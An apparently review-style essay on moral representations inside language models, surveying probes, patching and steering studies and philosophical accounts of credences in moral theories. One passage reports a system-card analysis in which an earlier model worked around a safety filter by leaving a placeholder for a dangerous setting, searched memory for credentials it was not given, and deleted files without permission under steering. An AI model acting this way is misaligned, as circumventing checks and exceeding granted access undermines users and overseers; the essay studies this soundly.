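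The phrases also differ in topic, so Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequences. In one set, a driver fails to fasten either a child's seatbelt or their own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so it had learned more than topics. The models' verdicts also favored the better version more strongly for the moral twin in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. However, when the researchers removed neurons chosen for responding more strongly to moral pairs, the verdicts on both twins weakened about equally. Those neurons seem to respond more to the kind of harm than to whether someone else suffers it.

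### A framing that only the tuned model uses

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report a much wider gap between what researchers can decode from a model and what the model uses. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, using texts that retell 100 events from the fantasy series *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each event has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. "Framing" here means the way a story is told, whereas in Shi's experiment it meant an appeal to rules or to consequences.

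For each text, they measured the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No", where a logit is the score that a model converts into a probability. "Yes" means that the actions were justified. These are the results for sympathetic compared with condemning versions:

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for the framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift towards "Yes" in logits | 0.04 | 12.18 |
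| Events with a shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between framing and verdict directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 195,000, while a shift of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.04. Yet the probes work almost equally well in both models. In the last row, the framing direction is the difference between the average hidden states for sympathetic and condemning texts, and the verdict direction is the difference between the vectors the model uses to output "Yes" and "No". The two directions are almost perpendicular in the base model, but in the tuned model about 9% of the framing direction's squared length lies along the verdict direction.

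Konrad and colleagues then checked whether the tuned model uses the information. For the 83 events whose two versions received clearly different verdicts, they copied the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from the run on the condemning version into the run on the sympathetic version. This produced 89% of the natural change in the verdict, and copying in the other direction produced 52%. Replacing the outputs of ten selected attention heads with their averages cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads gave a shift of about 12.4.

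They conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model uses its representation of moral framing, not whether it has one. The evidence for the tuned model is strong, but the base model's result is harder to interpret because its answers hardly depended on the texts. The reported uncertainty implies that the shift typically varied by about 0.6 logits from event to event in the base model, compared with about 14 in the tuned one. A base model may not treat such a prompt as a question to answer. Liga and colleagues instead gave models, half of them base models, a bare phrase followed by "is", and the models leaned towards approving words for the better version in 94% to 97% of pairs. Gemma's base version might likewise use moral information with a more suitable prompt.

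It's also unclear how much of what the probes detect is moral. Their accuracy was at least 0.85 at every layer, including the earliest, which suggests that vocabulary is often enough to identify the framing. The versions of an event can also differ in their facts. In one, the sympathetic narrator explains that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people, while the condemning narrator is a refugee boy who sees his village crushed. It could be reasonable to change a verdict in response to such facts.

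The tuned model's framing direction also aligned with other pairs of evaluative words, such as "good" and "bad" or "true" and "false". The average cosine was 0.16, compared with 0.04 for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". This resembles the general evaluation pathway that Liga and colleagues found, and the shared endorsement subspace in *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*

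Konrad and colleagues nevertheless regard the pathway's input as specifically moral, because positive and negative descriptions of food, music and weather produced almost no alignment at the same layer. But these descriptions don't judge anyone's conduct, so sympathetic and critical accounts of rude or imprudent behaviour would be a better control.

All ten tuned models tested, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, shifted towards "Yes" for sympathetic versions. Only Gemma-3-4B had a matched base model, so the claim about what tuning changes is based on a single pair. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan trained probes on ETHICS in that base model, and it's an open question whether the model used what those probes decoded.

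### Replacing a tuned state with a base state

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) compared base and tuned models by swapping hidden states between them. They studied the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional more readily if it is bad than if it is good. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional the side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10.

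In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the gap between bad and good side effects was larger after fine-tuning. Raimondi and colleagues then ran each scenario through both versions of a model and replaced the tuned model's hidden state at one layer with the base model's. Doing this at a single critical layer eliminated the effect.

They infer that specific layers contain the bias. But each layer's hidden state builds on those of earlier layers, so the swap undoes every change that fine-tuning made up to that layer. A swap that made all ratings alike would also remove the effect, whatever had caused it.

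The method could test Konrad and colleagues' conclusion more directly. Researchers could insert the base model's hidden states into the tuned Gemma at an early layer, before the framing direction aligns with the verdict. If the tuned model's verdict still shifted by about 12 logits, the base model's representation would contain the information the later layers require to produce the shift. If the shift disappeared, tuning must have changed the representation as well as how the model uses it.

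### Setting words and neuron labels

Wording might also influence a verdict by activating features for a story's setting. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, looked for signs of this with Transluce, a platform that generates a description of what each neuron responds to. They recorded the active neurons for 54 prompts and counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm" or "safety". They excluded 88 neurons from this category by hand.

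About 5% of the recorded neurons counted as ethical. In 31 variants of the trolley problem, where the model can divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, the first ethical neuron was typically third in order of activation, compared with ninth in other prompts. Groups of neurons related to the setting were also prominent. The largest group was about the military when the diversion required a military order, and about sport when the potential victims were sports fans.

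Dasdan and colleagues suggest that incidental words might determine which features a model uses to build its answer, so rewording a dilemma could change the verdict. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not intervene on any neuron. A model needs to represent the military to understand a military order, whether or not this affects its verdict. The pattern also has exceptions. A group about sport was among the ten largest in 8 of 17 prompts about other dilemmas and policies, including some with no connection to sport, and a variant about software activated only a small group related to programming.

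The 5% figure also doesn't imply that ethics plays a small role in the answer. If moral verdicts depend largely on a general evaluation pathway, many of the neurons involved may have descriptions without any ethical words. The word list can also overcount, because "safety" occurs in descriptions about emergency services. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to change the setting while keeping the moral facts fixed, then suppress the setting neurons to see whether any change in the verdict disappears.

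### Features for wrongdoing in a frontier model

The most capable models are closed, so usually only their developers can run such experiments on them. Anthropic published one such analysis in its April 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. The analysis used earlier versions of the model and examined their behavior during tasks rather than their verdicts on dilemmas.

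Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. Anthropic then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. It discarded groups of transcripts where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and staff reviewed the most concerning of the rest.

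In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this workaround, a feature that Anthropic labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic takes this to mean that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong. The label alone can't establish that, because such a feature might also respond to breaking technical rules, or to mistakes that usually precede an apology. Testing for these possibilities requires controls like those of Liga and colleagues.

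Another transcript illustrates the difference between representing a violation and condemning it. After a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned to leave a place for the user to add it later. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, but a second tool, a model trained to describe hidden states in words, described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features track circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. The tool can invent details, so its descriptions are weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

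Anthropic intervened on a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a case where the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching, and the model pursued its task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In other cases, adding a moderate amount made the bad action more likely, while adding a larger amount made it less likely.

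Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and its bad connotation. A small increase makes the action more salient, while a large one triggers refusal. In support, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative, with "hateful" and "disgusted" among the top three. However, the similarity is slight. The highest cosine is 0.13, so even the closest vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

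In a separate set of transcripts, steering the model with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. A direction for positive feeling is therefore a poor substitute for a direction for moral approval, even if the two are hard to tell apart in short sentences about good and bad acts. Anthropic had also found emotion-related representations that affect behaviour in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

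Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. It could not attribute the model's changed behaviour simply to features becoming more or less active. Researchers who establish what a feature does in one version of a model would therefore have to test it again in the next.

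## What would make an internal state a credence in a moral theory

Nobody has yet published a measurement, taken from hidden states, of how strongly a language model believes a moral theory. The closest attempts are the separate probes that Xu and colleagues trained for deontology and utilitarianism, and the distribution over five theories that Huang and colleagues predicted. Xu and colleagues say that they do not claim direct access to a model's "epistemic state". Whether a better probe could succeed depends on what credences are, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

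### What kind of thing a credence is

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes two traditions. Mentalists think that credences are real psychological states which, together with desires, explain what an agent does. Behaviourists think that credences are numbers that summarise a pattern of choices and need not correspond to anything in the head.

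Mentalism suits research on language models, because researchers can read and edit hidden states far more precisely than brain states. It also allows for a difference between what a model believes and what it says. One dataset in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* has the model answer "as someone who subscribes to utilitarian principles". A model that follows this instruction will sound like a utilitarian whatever its credence in utilitarianism. If credences are internal states, researchers could in principle find that the credence stayed the same while the answers changed.

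The behaviourist tradition goes back to Frank Ramsey, who argued in 1926 that choices reveal credences. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if a coin lands heads thinks rain more likely than heads. Leonard Savage later proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of credences. David Lewis treated belief as a problem of interpretation, solved by finding the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of a physical system, given its evidence and training. Daniel Dennett went further, holding that a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). On such accounts, we can attribute a credence without using a probe.

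The best recent evidence for applying this approach to language models comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, the model answered 16 questions. Some asked how likely the disease was, for example, and others asked whether to test the patient or whether to accept a bet with stated payoffs. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number per case, z, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, their formula is

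ln(P / (1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ ln(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model says yes, and αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case. In the most capable models, a z inferred from one group of answers put the cases in the right order on the other answers about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number per case didn't detectably improve the predictions.

If being predictable in this way is enough for having credences, these models have credences about kidney disease. Extending the result to moral theories is harder, because the decisions alone do not fix the scale of z in this formula. Doubling ln(z / (1 − z)) for every case and halving every βⱼ leaves all the predicted decisions unchanged but turns a z of 0.6 into 0.69. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the model's numerical probability reports equal z on average. Researchers can also check whether about 60% of patients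 given a probability of 0.6 have the disease, but they have no such check for a report that utilitarianism has a probability of 0.6.

It is also unclear whether such a credence would belong to a model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If a credence in utilitarianism varied as much, a measurement from one conversation would be a poor guide to the credence in the next.

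Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but judge the evidence inconclusive. A model's abilities might result from statistical patterns in language without any state that works like a degree of belief. Successful probes for truth don't establish that a model has credences either. They could be detecting desires whose strength happens to correlate with truth, or a belief-like state that doesn't come in degrees.

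It is more doubtful that a language model has credences in moral theories than that it has beliefs about facts. A model that tracks facts will predict text about them better, which is a reason to expect training to produce something like factual beliefs. But to predict what a utilitarian or a Kantian will write next, a model needs to know which theory the author accepts, and it doesn't need a view about which theory is true. Success at predicting text is therefore little reason to expect a model to have a settled moral outlook, though later training could still give it one.

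It is also hard to infer a credence from a model's outputs. Suppose a model asked "Is utilitarianism correct?" answers "yes" with probability 0.3, "no" with probability 0.2 and "perhaps" with probability 0.5. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, but this ignores the most likely answer, which also expresses an attitude. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word such as "perhaps" with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Output probabilities also vary with the wording of the question and with the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random. If "yes" has a probability of 0.73 and "no" 0.27 at temperature 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training is the least arbitrary choice, but they know of no mechanism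 that would make the frequency of an answer match a credence even at that temperature.

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in hidden states for a practical reason. A model cannot collect its winnings from a bet and may not care about money, so the methods of Ramsey and Savage are hard to apply, but every hidden state can be inspected. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument for factual questions, because answers to hypothetical bets turned out to be quite informative. But nobody has shown the same for moral theories, and it would be hard to distinguish a sincere utilitarian from a consistent impersonation of one by behaviour alone.

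### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They designed these conditions with factual beliefs in mind, and some are much harder to apply to moral theories.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the representation be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest measuring accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which an agent expects the best score by reporting its actual credence. In the Brier rule, for example, a credence of x scores 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a score of

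0.6 × [1 − (1 − x)²] + 0.4 × [1 − x²]

from reporting x, and this is highest at x = 0.6. If the claim is that utilitarianism is correct, a credence of 0.6 scores 0.84 if it is and 0.64 if it isn't, and nobody can establish which score the model has earned. Grading the model on what utilitarianism implies would not help.

Researchers might avoid this obstacle by finding a direction for truth using settled factual claims and then applying it to the sentence "Utilitarianism is correct". But the direction may track something that only coincides with truth in the training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier truth probe that had been trained on sentences without negations. Its accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the dataset included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A direction might also track whether most Westerners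 believe a claim, or whether readers could easily verify it. These properties agree with truth for the capital of France but may not for utilitarianism, so the direction could be less reliable for moral claims than for the factual claims used to find it.

A coherent set of credences obeys the laws of probability, extends to logical combinations of claims, and doesn't change when someone rewords a claim. The coherence condition applies fairly well to moral theories, because theories have logical consequences. If classic utilitarianism implies that the householder's lie is right, a coherent model's credence that the lie is right must be at least as high as its credence in classic utilitarianism. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same four conditions to emotion representations, but notes that emotions do not entail one another, so it is unclear what consistency would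 require of them.

We should not expect a model's credences to be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' credences about facts were rarely exactly coherent, although modest adjustments were generally enough to make them so. Moral theories raise a further technical difficulty because they are usually thought to be necessarily true if they are true at all, and standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, point out that mathematics has the same problem. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th decimal digit of π can reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, even though the answer is not a matter of chance.

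Coherence alone is not enough to identify a credence, because other quantities obey the same laws. For example, if each philosopher favours exactly one theory, the shares of philosophers who favour each theory sum to 1, and rewording the theories doesn't change them. A model that had learned these shares could represent them coherently without having any view of its own. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses "credence" for this kind of quantity. It assigns each theory a number between 0 and 1, summing to 1 across theories, to represent the proportion of people who support it. These numbers are inputs to a decision procedure, not measurements of a model's hidden states.

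Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across different subjects. Xu and colleagues trained a new probe for every theory, and the probes transferred poorly, so they don't meet this condition. The same method would also have to decode a model's credence in utilitarianism from a question about medicine and from one about lying. There is some evidence against uniformity even for plain facts. Herrmann and Levinstein cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth differed between positive and negated statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a partly pragmatic condition, and they expect that better methods could reveal a common pattern that simple probes miss.

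Szabo and Modgil, by contrast, think credences should vary with the situation. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of scarce insulin that dozens of people may need later. It has no time to forecast the blockade properly, so Szabo and Modgil lower its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin. This is a sensible precaution, but the robot is uncertain about what will happen, and its credence that utilitarianism is correct could stay the same. A researcher who measured only the weight given to utilitarian considerations would mistake uncertainty about outcomes for a lower credence in utilitarianism.

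The last condition, use, requires the representation to affect the model's output as a belief would. For factual beliefs, researchers can switch a representation from true to false and see whether performance suffers. If switching the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" makes a model recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the model was using that representation. The test is less clear for moral theories because a belief affects behaviour only together with other states. Herrmann and Levinstein note that accurate beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform. A model with a high credence in utilitarianism could still follow a user's instructions that conflict with it, and a model without that credence could give utilitarian verdicts because its user requested them.

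### From probe outputs to credences

The simplest candidate for a measured credence is the probability that a probe produces. Take a case in which Xu and colleagues' deontology probe gives p_d = 0.9 and their utilitarian probe gives p_u = 0.2. Their training labels don't concern whether a theory is true, but suppose for the sake of argument that the first number is the probability that an act is permissible if deontology is correct, and the second is the probability that it is permissible if utilitarianism is. Let c be the model's credence in deontology, and suppose that it considers no other theory. Its credence that the act is permissible should then be

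0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.7c

The two probe outputs are compatible with every value of c from 0 to 1, because they indicate what follows from each theory but not the value of c. The credence that the act is permissible rises from 0.2 when c is 0 to 0.9 when c is 1.

Dividing each probe's output by their total does not give a credence in each theory. If the outputs for "this act is permissible" are 0.9 for deontology and 0.2 for utilitarianism, the division gives about 0.82 and 0.18. But the researchers could just as well have trained the probes to predict that the act is wrong. The same hidden state would then give 0.1 and 0.8, or about 0.11 and 0.89 after division. A credence in a theory cannot depend on whether someone asks if an act is permissible or if it is wrong.

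A softmax function, like the one in Huang and colleagues' probe, also makes scores for several theories sum to 1, but the result depends on how finely a researcher divides the theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has a credence of 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory and 0.6 in utilitarianism. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 0.3, so her total for utilitarianism stays at 0.6, as it should. Suppose a researcher has one probe for deontology and one for utilitarianism, and both produce the same score, so the softmax function gives each theory 0.5. If the researcher adds a probe for a second version of utilitarianism and it also produces that score, each probe gets a third, and the total for utilitarianism rises to 0.67, although the model hasn't changed.

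Researchers could instead train a probe to predict the probability that the model itself reports for utilitarianism. The labels would then at least be about the right subject. But any defects in the reports would carry over to the probe, and its success would not show that the model has a credence distinct from what it is about to say.

Another candidate for a credence is the relative length of a hidden state's projections onto the directions for two theories. Suppose a hidden state has the entries (3, 2), the first along a utilitarian direction and the second along a deontological one. The utilitarian share is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. If the next step in the model adds the two entries, the result is 5. Now suppose the second entry is three times as large, and the next step divides it by 3 before adding. The hidden state is then (3, 6) and the result is still 3 + 6/3 = 5, but the utilitarian share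 has fallen to 3 / (3 + 6) ≈ 0.33.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalizes from examples of this kind. If rewriting a network's parameters changes an internal quantity but none of the network's outputs, that quantity depends on how the parameters express the function and is not a property of the function itself. Real models allow such rewriting. In standard attention, for example, rescaling the query vectors can cancel a rescaling of the key vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar freedom at the end of the network, where a change of coordinates that affects both the final hidden state and the vectors for possible next words leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

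This freedom varies between parts of a network. Rescaling queries and keys, for example, leaves the hidden states between layers unchanged. Yao and colleagues also accept that lengths are facts about one trained network, though researchers would have to show that they are stable across training runs before drawing a wider conclusion. The researcher must still choose a zero point. If the average hidden state is (2, 0), measuring from there turns (3, 2) into (1, 2), and the utilitarian share falls from 0.6 to 0.33. Similarly, the weights that users set in Yuan and colleagues' method depend on a constant that the researchers choose. Even if everyone agreed on these choices, a long projection might mean only that the text is about utilitarianism.

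### The scale problem

The most promising candidate is a weight that the model itself applies when it combines the verdicts of different theories. To see what such a weight could mean, recall that someone who is uncertain about morality can weigh how much is at stake according to each theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend this approach for theories whose judgments are comparable. They use "choiceworthiness" for how good an option is according to a theory, all things considered, and recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

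EC(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ CWᵢ(a)

where cᵢ is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to that theory.

In one of their cases, Susan is split 50/50 in her credence about whether chimpanzees' welfare matters morally. Option A is extremely wrong if it matters and permissible if it doesn't. Option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. If "extremely wrong" is −100, "slightly wrong" is −1 and "permissible" is 0, A and C each have an expected choiceworthiness of −50, while B has −1. Susan should choose B, even though she is certain that it is slightly wrong, because it avoids the risk of doing something extremely wrong. She would never choose B if she followed whichever theory she had the most credence in.

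Suppose that researchers found this kind of weighing inside a model. They identify an internal score s₁(a) for how well an act does according to utilitarianism, another score s₂(a) for Kantian deontology, and a verdict signal that combines them:

V(a) = w₁ s₁(a) + w₂ s₂(a)

They measure w₁ = w₂ = 0.6. It is tempting to conclude that the model has equal credence in the two theories. But if the model is maximising expected choiceworthiness, each weight is a product, wᵢ = cᵢkᵢ. Here cᵢ is the credence, and kᵢ is a scale that converts the theory's internal score into a common unit of choiceworthiness. Many combinations give the same weights:

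| Credences (c₁, c₂) | Scales (k₁, k₂) | Weights (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 1.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.67, 6 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Any credence c₁ strictly between 0 and 1 works, with k₁ = 0.6 / c₁ and k₂ = 0.6 / (1 − c₁). All these models would give the same verdict signal for every act, so studying more acts wouldn't narrow down c₁. Steering along either score wouldn't help either, since it would change the verdict by the same amount in each model. With n theories, researchers can measure n weights, but they have n − 1 independent credences and n scales to determine.

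The weights would not establish that the model is uncertain, because a model certain of a single theory that counts welfare and duty equally would have the same weights. A model with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 that always followed the theory with the higher credence would have weights of 1 and 0. Inferring credences from weights therefore assumes both that the model is uncertain and that it responds to uncertainty by maximising expected choiceworthiness.

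The same problem limits Ramsey's and Savage's methods here. To infer credences from choices, they need prizes whose value doesn't depend on the claim in question. A dollar is worth about the same whether or not it rains, so someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if a coin lands heads seems to think rain is more likely. But moral theories determine what acts are worth. Someone who refuses to lie to save a life might have a high credence in Kant's view, or a low credence combined with the thought that lying would be a terrible wrong if Kant were right.

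One response is that the scales might be facts to discover, like credences. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an argument that there are no such facts. We can compare differences in choiceworthiness within a theory by looking at how it ranks gambles. If a guarantee of B is exactly as good as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C, then B lies halfway between A and C. But doubling all of a theory's numbers doesn't change how it ranks gambles. If choiceworthiness consists only of such rankings, each theory's unit is arbitrary, and it makes no sense to ask whether a unit of utilitarian choiceworthiness is larger than a Kantian one.

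Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism by the average. If each person now has one unit of happiness, the policy raises the total by 6 billion units and lowers the average by half a unit. If a unit of the total counts the same as a unit of the average, the policy is best for anyone whose credence in average utilitarianism is below about 99.99999999%. A model that scored acts in these units would be indifferent about the policy only if it weighted the average about 12 billion times as heavily as the total. Those weights would look like near-certainty in average utilitarianism, but they could just as well come from equal credences and a different scale.

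A researcher could remove the ambiguity by convention, for example by rescaling every theory's scores to the same range. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind for moral decisions, to give each theory an equal say. MacAskill and colleagues argue against such rules with an example of two utilitarian theories, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures:

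| Option | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Intuitively, 100 humans should have the same value on both theories, and they do before rescaling. Rescaling makes humans worth a fifth as much on the second theory as on the first.

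The choice of scale affects which credences we attribute to a model. Suppose the verdict signal for the three options is 0, 100 and 300. With the original scores, the weights that produce these values are 0.5 and 0.5, which suggests equal credences. With the rescaled scores, the weights are 0.5 and 2.5. Divided by their total, they give a credence of 0.17 in the theory that counts only humans and 0.83 in the other. Researchers who standardise hidden-state scores before comparing weights face the same choice, even if they think of it as routine data preparation.

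MacAskill and colleagues still allow that some theories can be compared. If two theories differ on a single issue, we can often compare them naturally, because they should assign the same differences in value to cases where that issue doesn't arise. The two utilitarian theories should agree about options that affect only humans, which fixes their relative scale. Given the further assumptions about how the model decides, the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 could then count as evidence of equal credences.

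Utilitarianism and Kantian deontology have no equally clear set of shared cases to fix a common scale. The same act is often wrong under both, but that doesn't show it is equally wrong under both. Kant's ban on lying is even harder to place on a common scale, because an absolute ban has no obvious finite value to put into the sum. If lying counted as infinitely bad, even a credence of 0.001 in Kant's view would be enough for the ban to outweigh the life of the man in the house. Researchers would have a better chance of reading credences from internal weights if they used theories that differ only over whether animals count.

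## Tests that could validate or refute a credence reading

Suppose a research group reports that its probe reads a model's credence in utilitarianism as 0.7. Other researchers could test this claim in several ways. The weakest tests would check only whether the probe reads something stable from the model's hidden states, while the strongest would check whether what it reads behaves as a degree of belief in a theory would.

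### Control tasks, paraphrase and new sources

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, even if the hidden states contain little relevant structure. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognise nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred, and trained the probes again. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which label goes with which word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

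| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network does almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation because they give each word a single label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the vectors came from a random model, so selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

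Moral scenarios need a different control because most of them occur only once. Memorising random labels for the training scenarios wouldn't help with new ones, so any probe would score at chance on the control and look selective. The control has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a text. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels within each position preserves that shortcut but breaks any other link between the hidden states and the labels. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

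The group with the credence probe could likewise shuffle its labels among dilemmas that share a source, topic and template. If the probe does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it has learned about sources, topics and templates. For directions computed as a difference of means, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds a second control that replaces the direction with random ones.

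Next, the researchers reword every test prompt without changing its meaning, a test that Xu and colleagues' ETHICS probes largely failed. They also apply the probe to dilemmas by other writers and in other formats. This is a harder test for a credence probe than for a verdict probe. If every score drops by the same amount on a new source, a verdict probe still ranks the acts correctly and needs only a new cut-off. But a credence reading has failed if it falls from 0.7 to 0.4 because someone else wrote the dilemma, since the score itself is supposed to be the model's credence.

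### Convergent and discriminant validity

A stable reading could still measure the wrong thing. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two requirements for psychological measures. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). They recommended measuring several traits by several methods, since two scores can correlate just because they come from the same method.

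Correlations require variation, and a model's credence in utilitarianism shouldn't vary between dilemmas. The researchers would therefore have to compare models, for example 50 versions of one model with different further training. In each version they would measure two traits, the credence and the model's confidence in its verdicts, both with probes and from written answers. These invented correlations show a good and a bad result:

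| Correlation of the probe's credence reading with | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Credence according to written answers | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Verdict confidence according to a probe | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Verdict confidence according to written answers | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The result counts against a credence reading if the probe's output agrees more closely with a probe for a different trait than with another kind of measurement of the same trait. The two probes must then share something other than a credence.

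The value of the comparison depends on which neighbouring traits are used. Credence in a rival theory is a poor choice, since it should fall as credence in utilitarianism rises. Better choices are how much a text discusses utilitarianism, how pleasant its events are, and whether the prompt asks for a theory at all. In two studies of other internal states, such comparisons showed that the more specific label was not justified. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* compared moral judgments with judgments of manners and prudence, and Xu and Sun compared each theory's steering vector with its rival's.

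Methods can also agree without measuring the model's own credence. If a model has learned how many philosophers accept utilitarianism, a probe might recover that figure and the model's written answers might contain it too.

### Patching and its pitfalls

A probe can meet both requirements even if the model never uses the state the probe detects. Researchers therefore need to change the state and see how the model's answers change. If the state is a credence in utilitarianism, raising it should make the model more likely to accept the lie to the man with the sword. It should barely affect the model's verdict on ordinary theft, which both theories condemn, or its account of what Kant thought. If all three answers change, the edit has probably disturbed the model in some general way. If an edit of adequate size changes none of them, that counts against the credence reading.

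Even the expected pattern can mislead when researchers patch only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network. For an input x, its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x) and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the network returns x. The signal travels through h₃. The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always 0.

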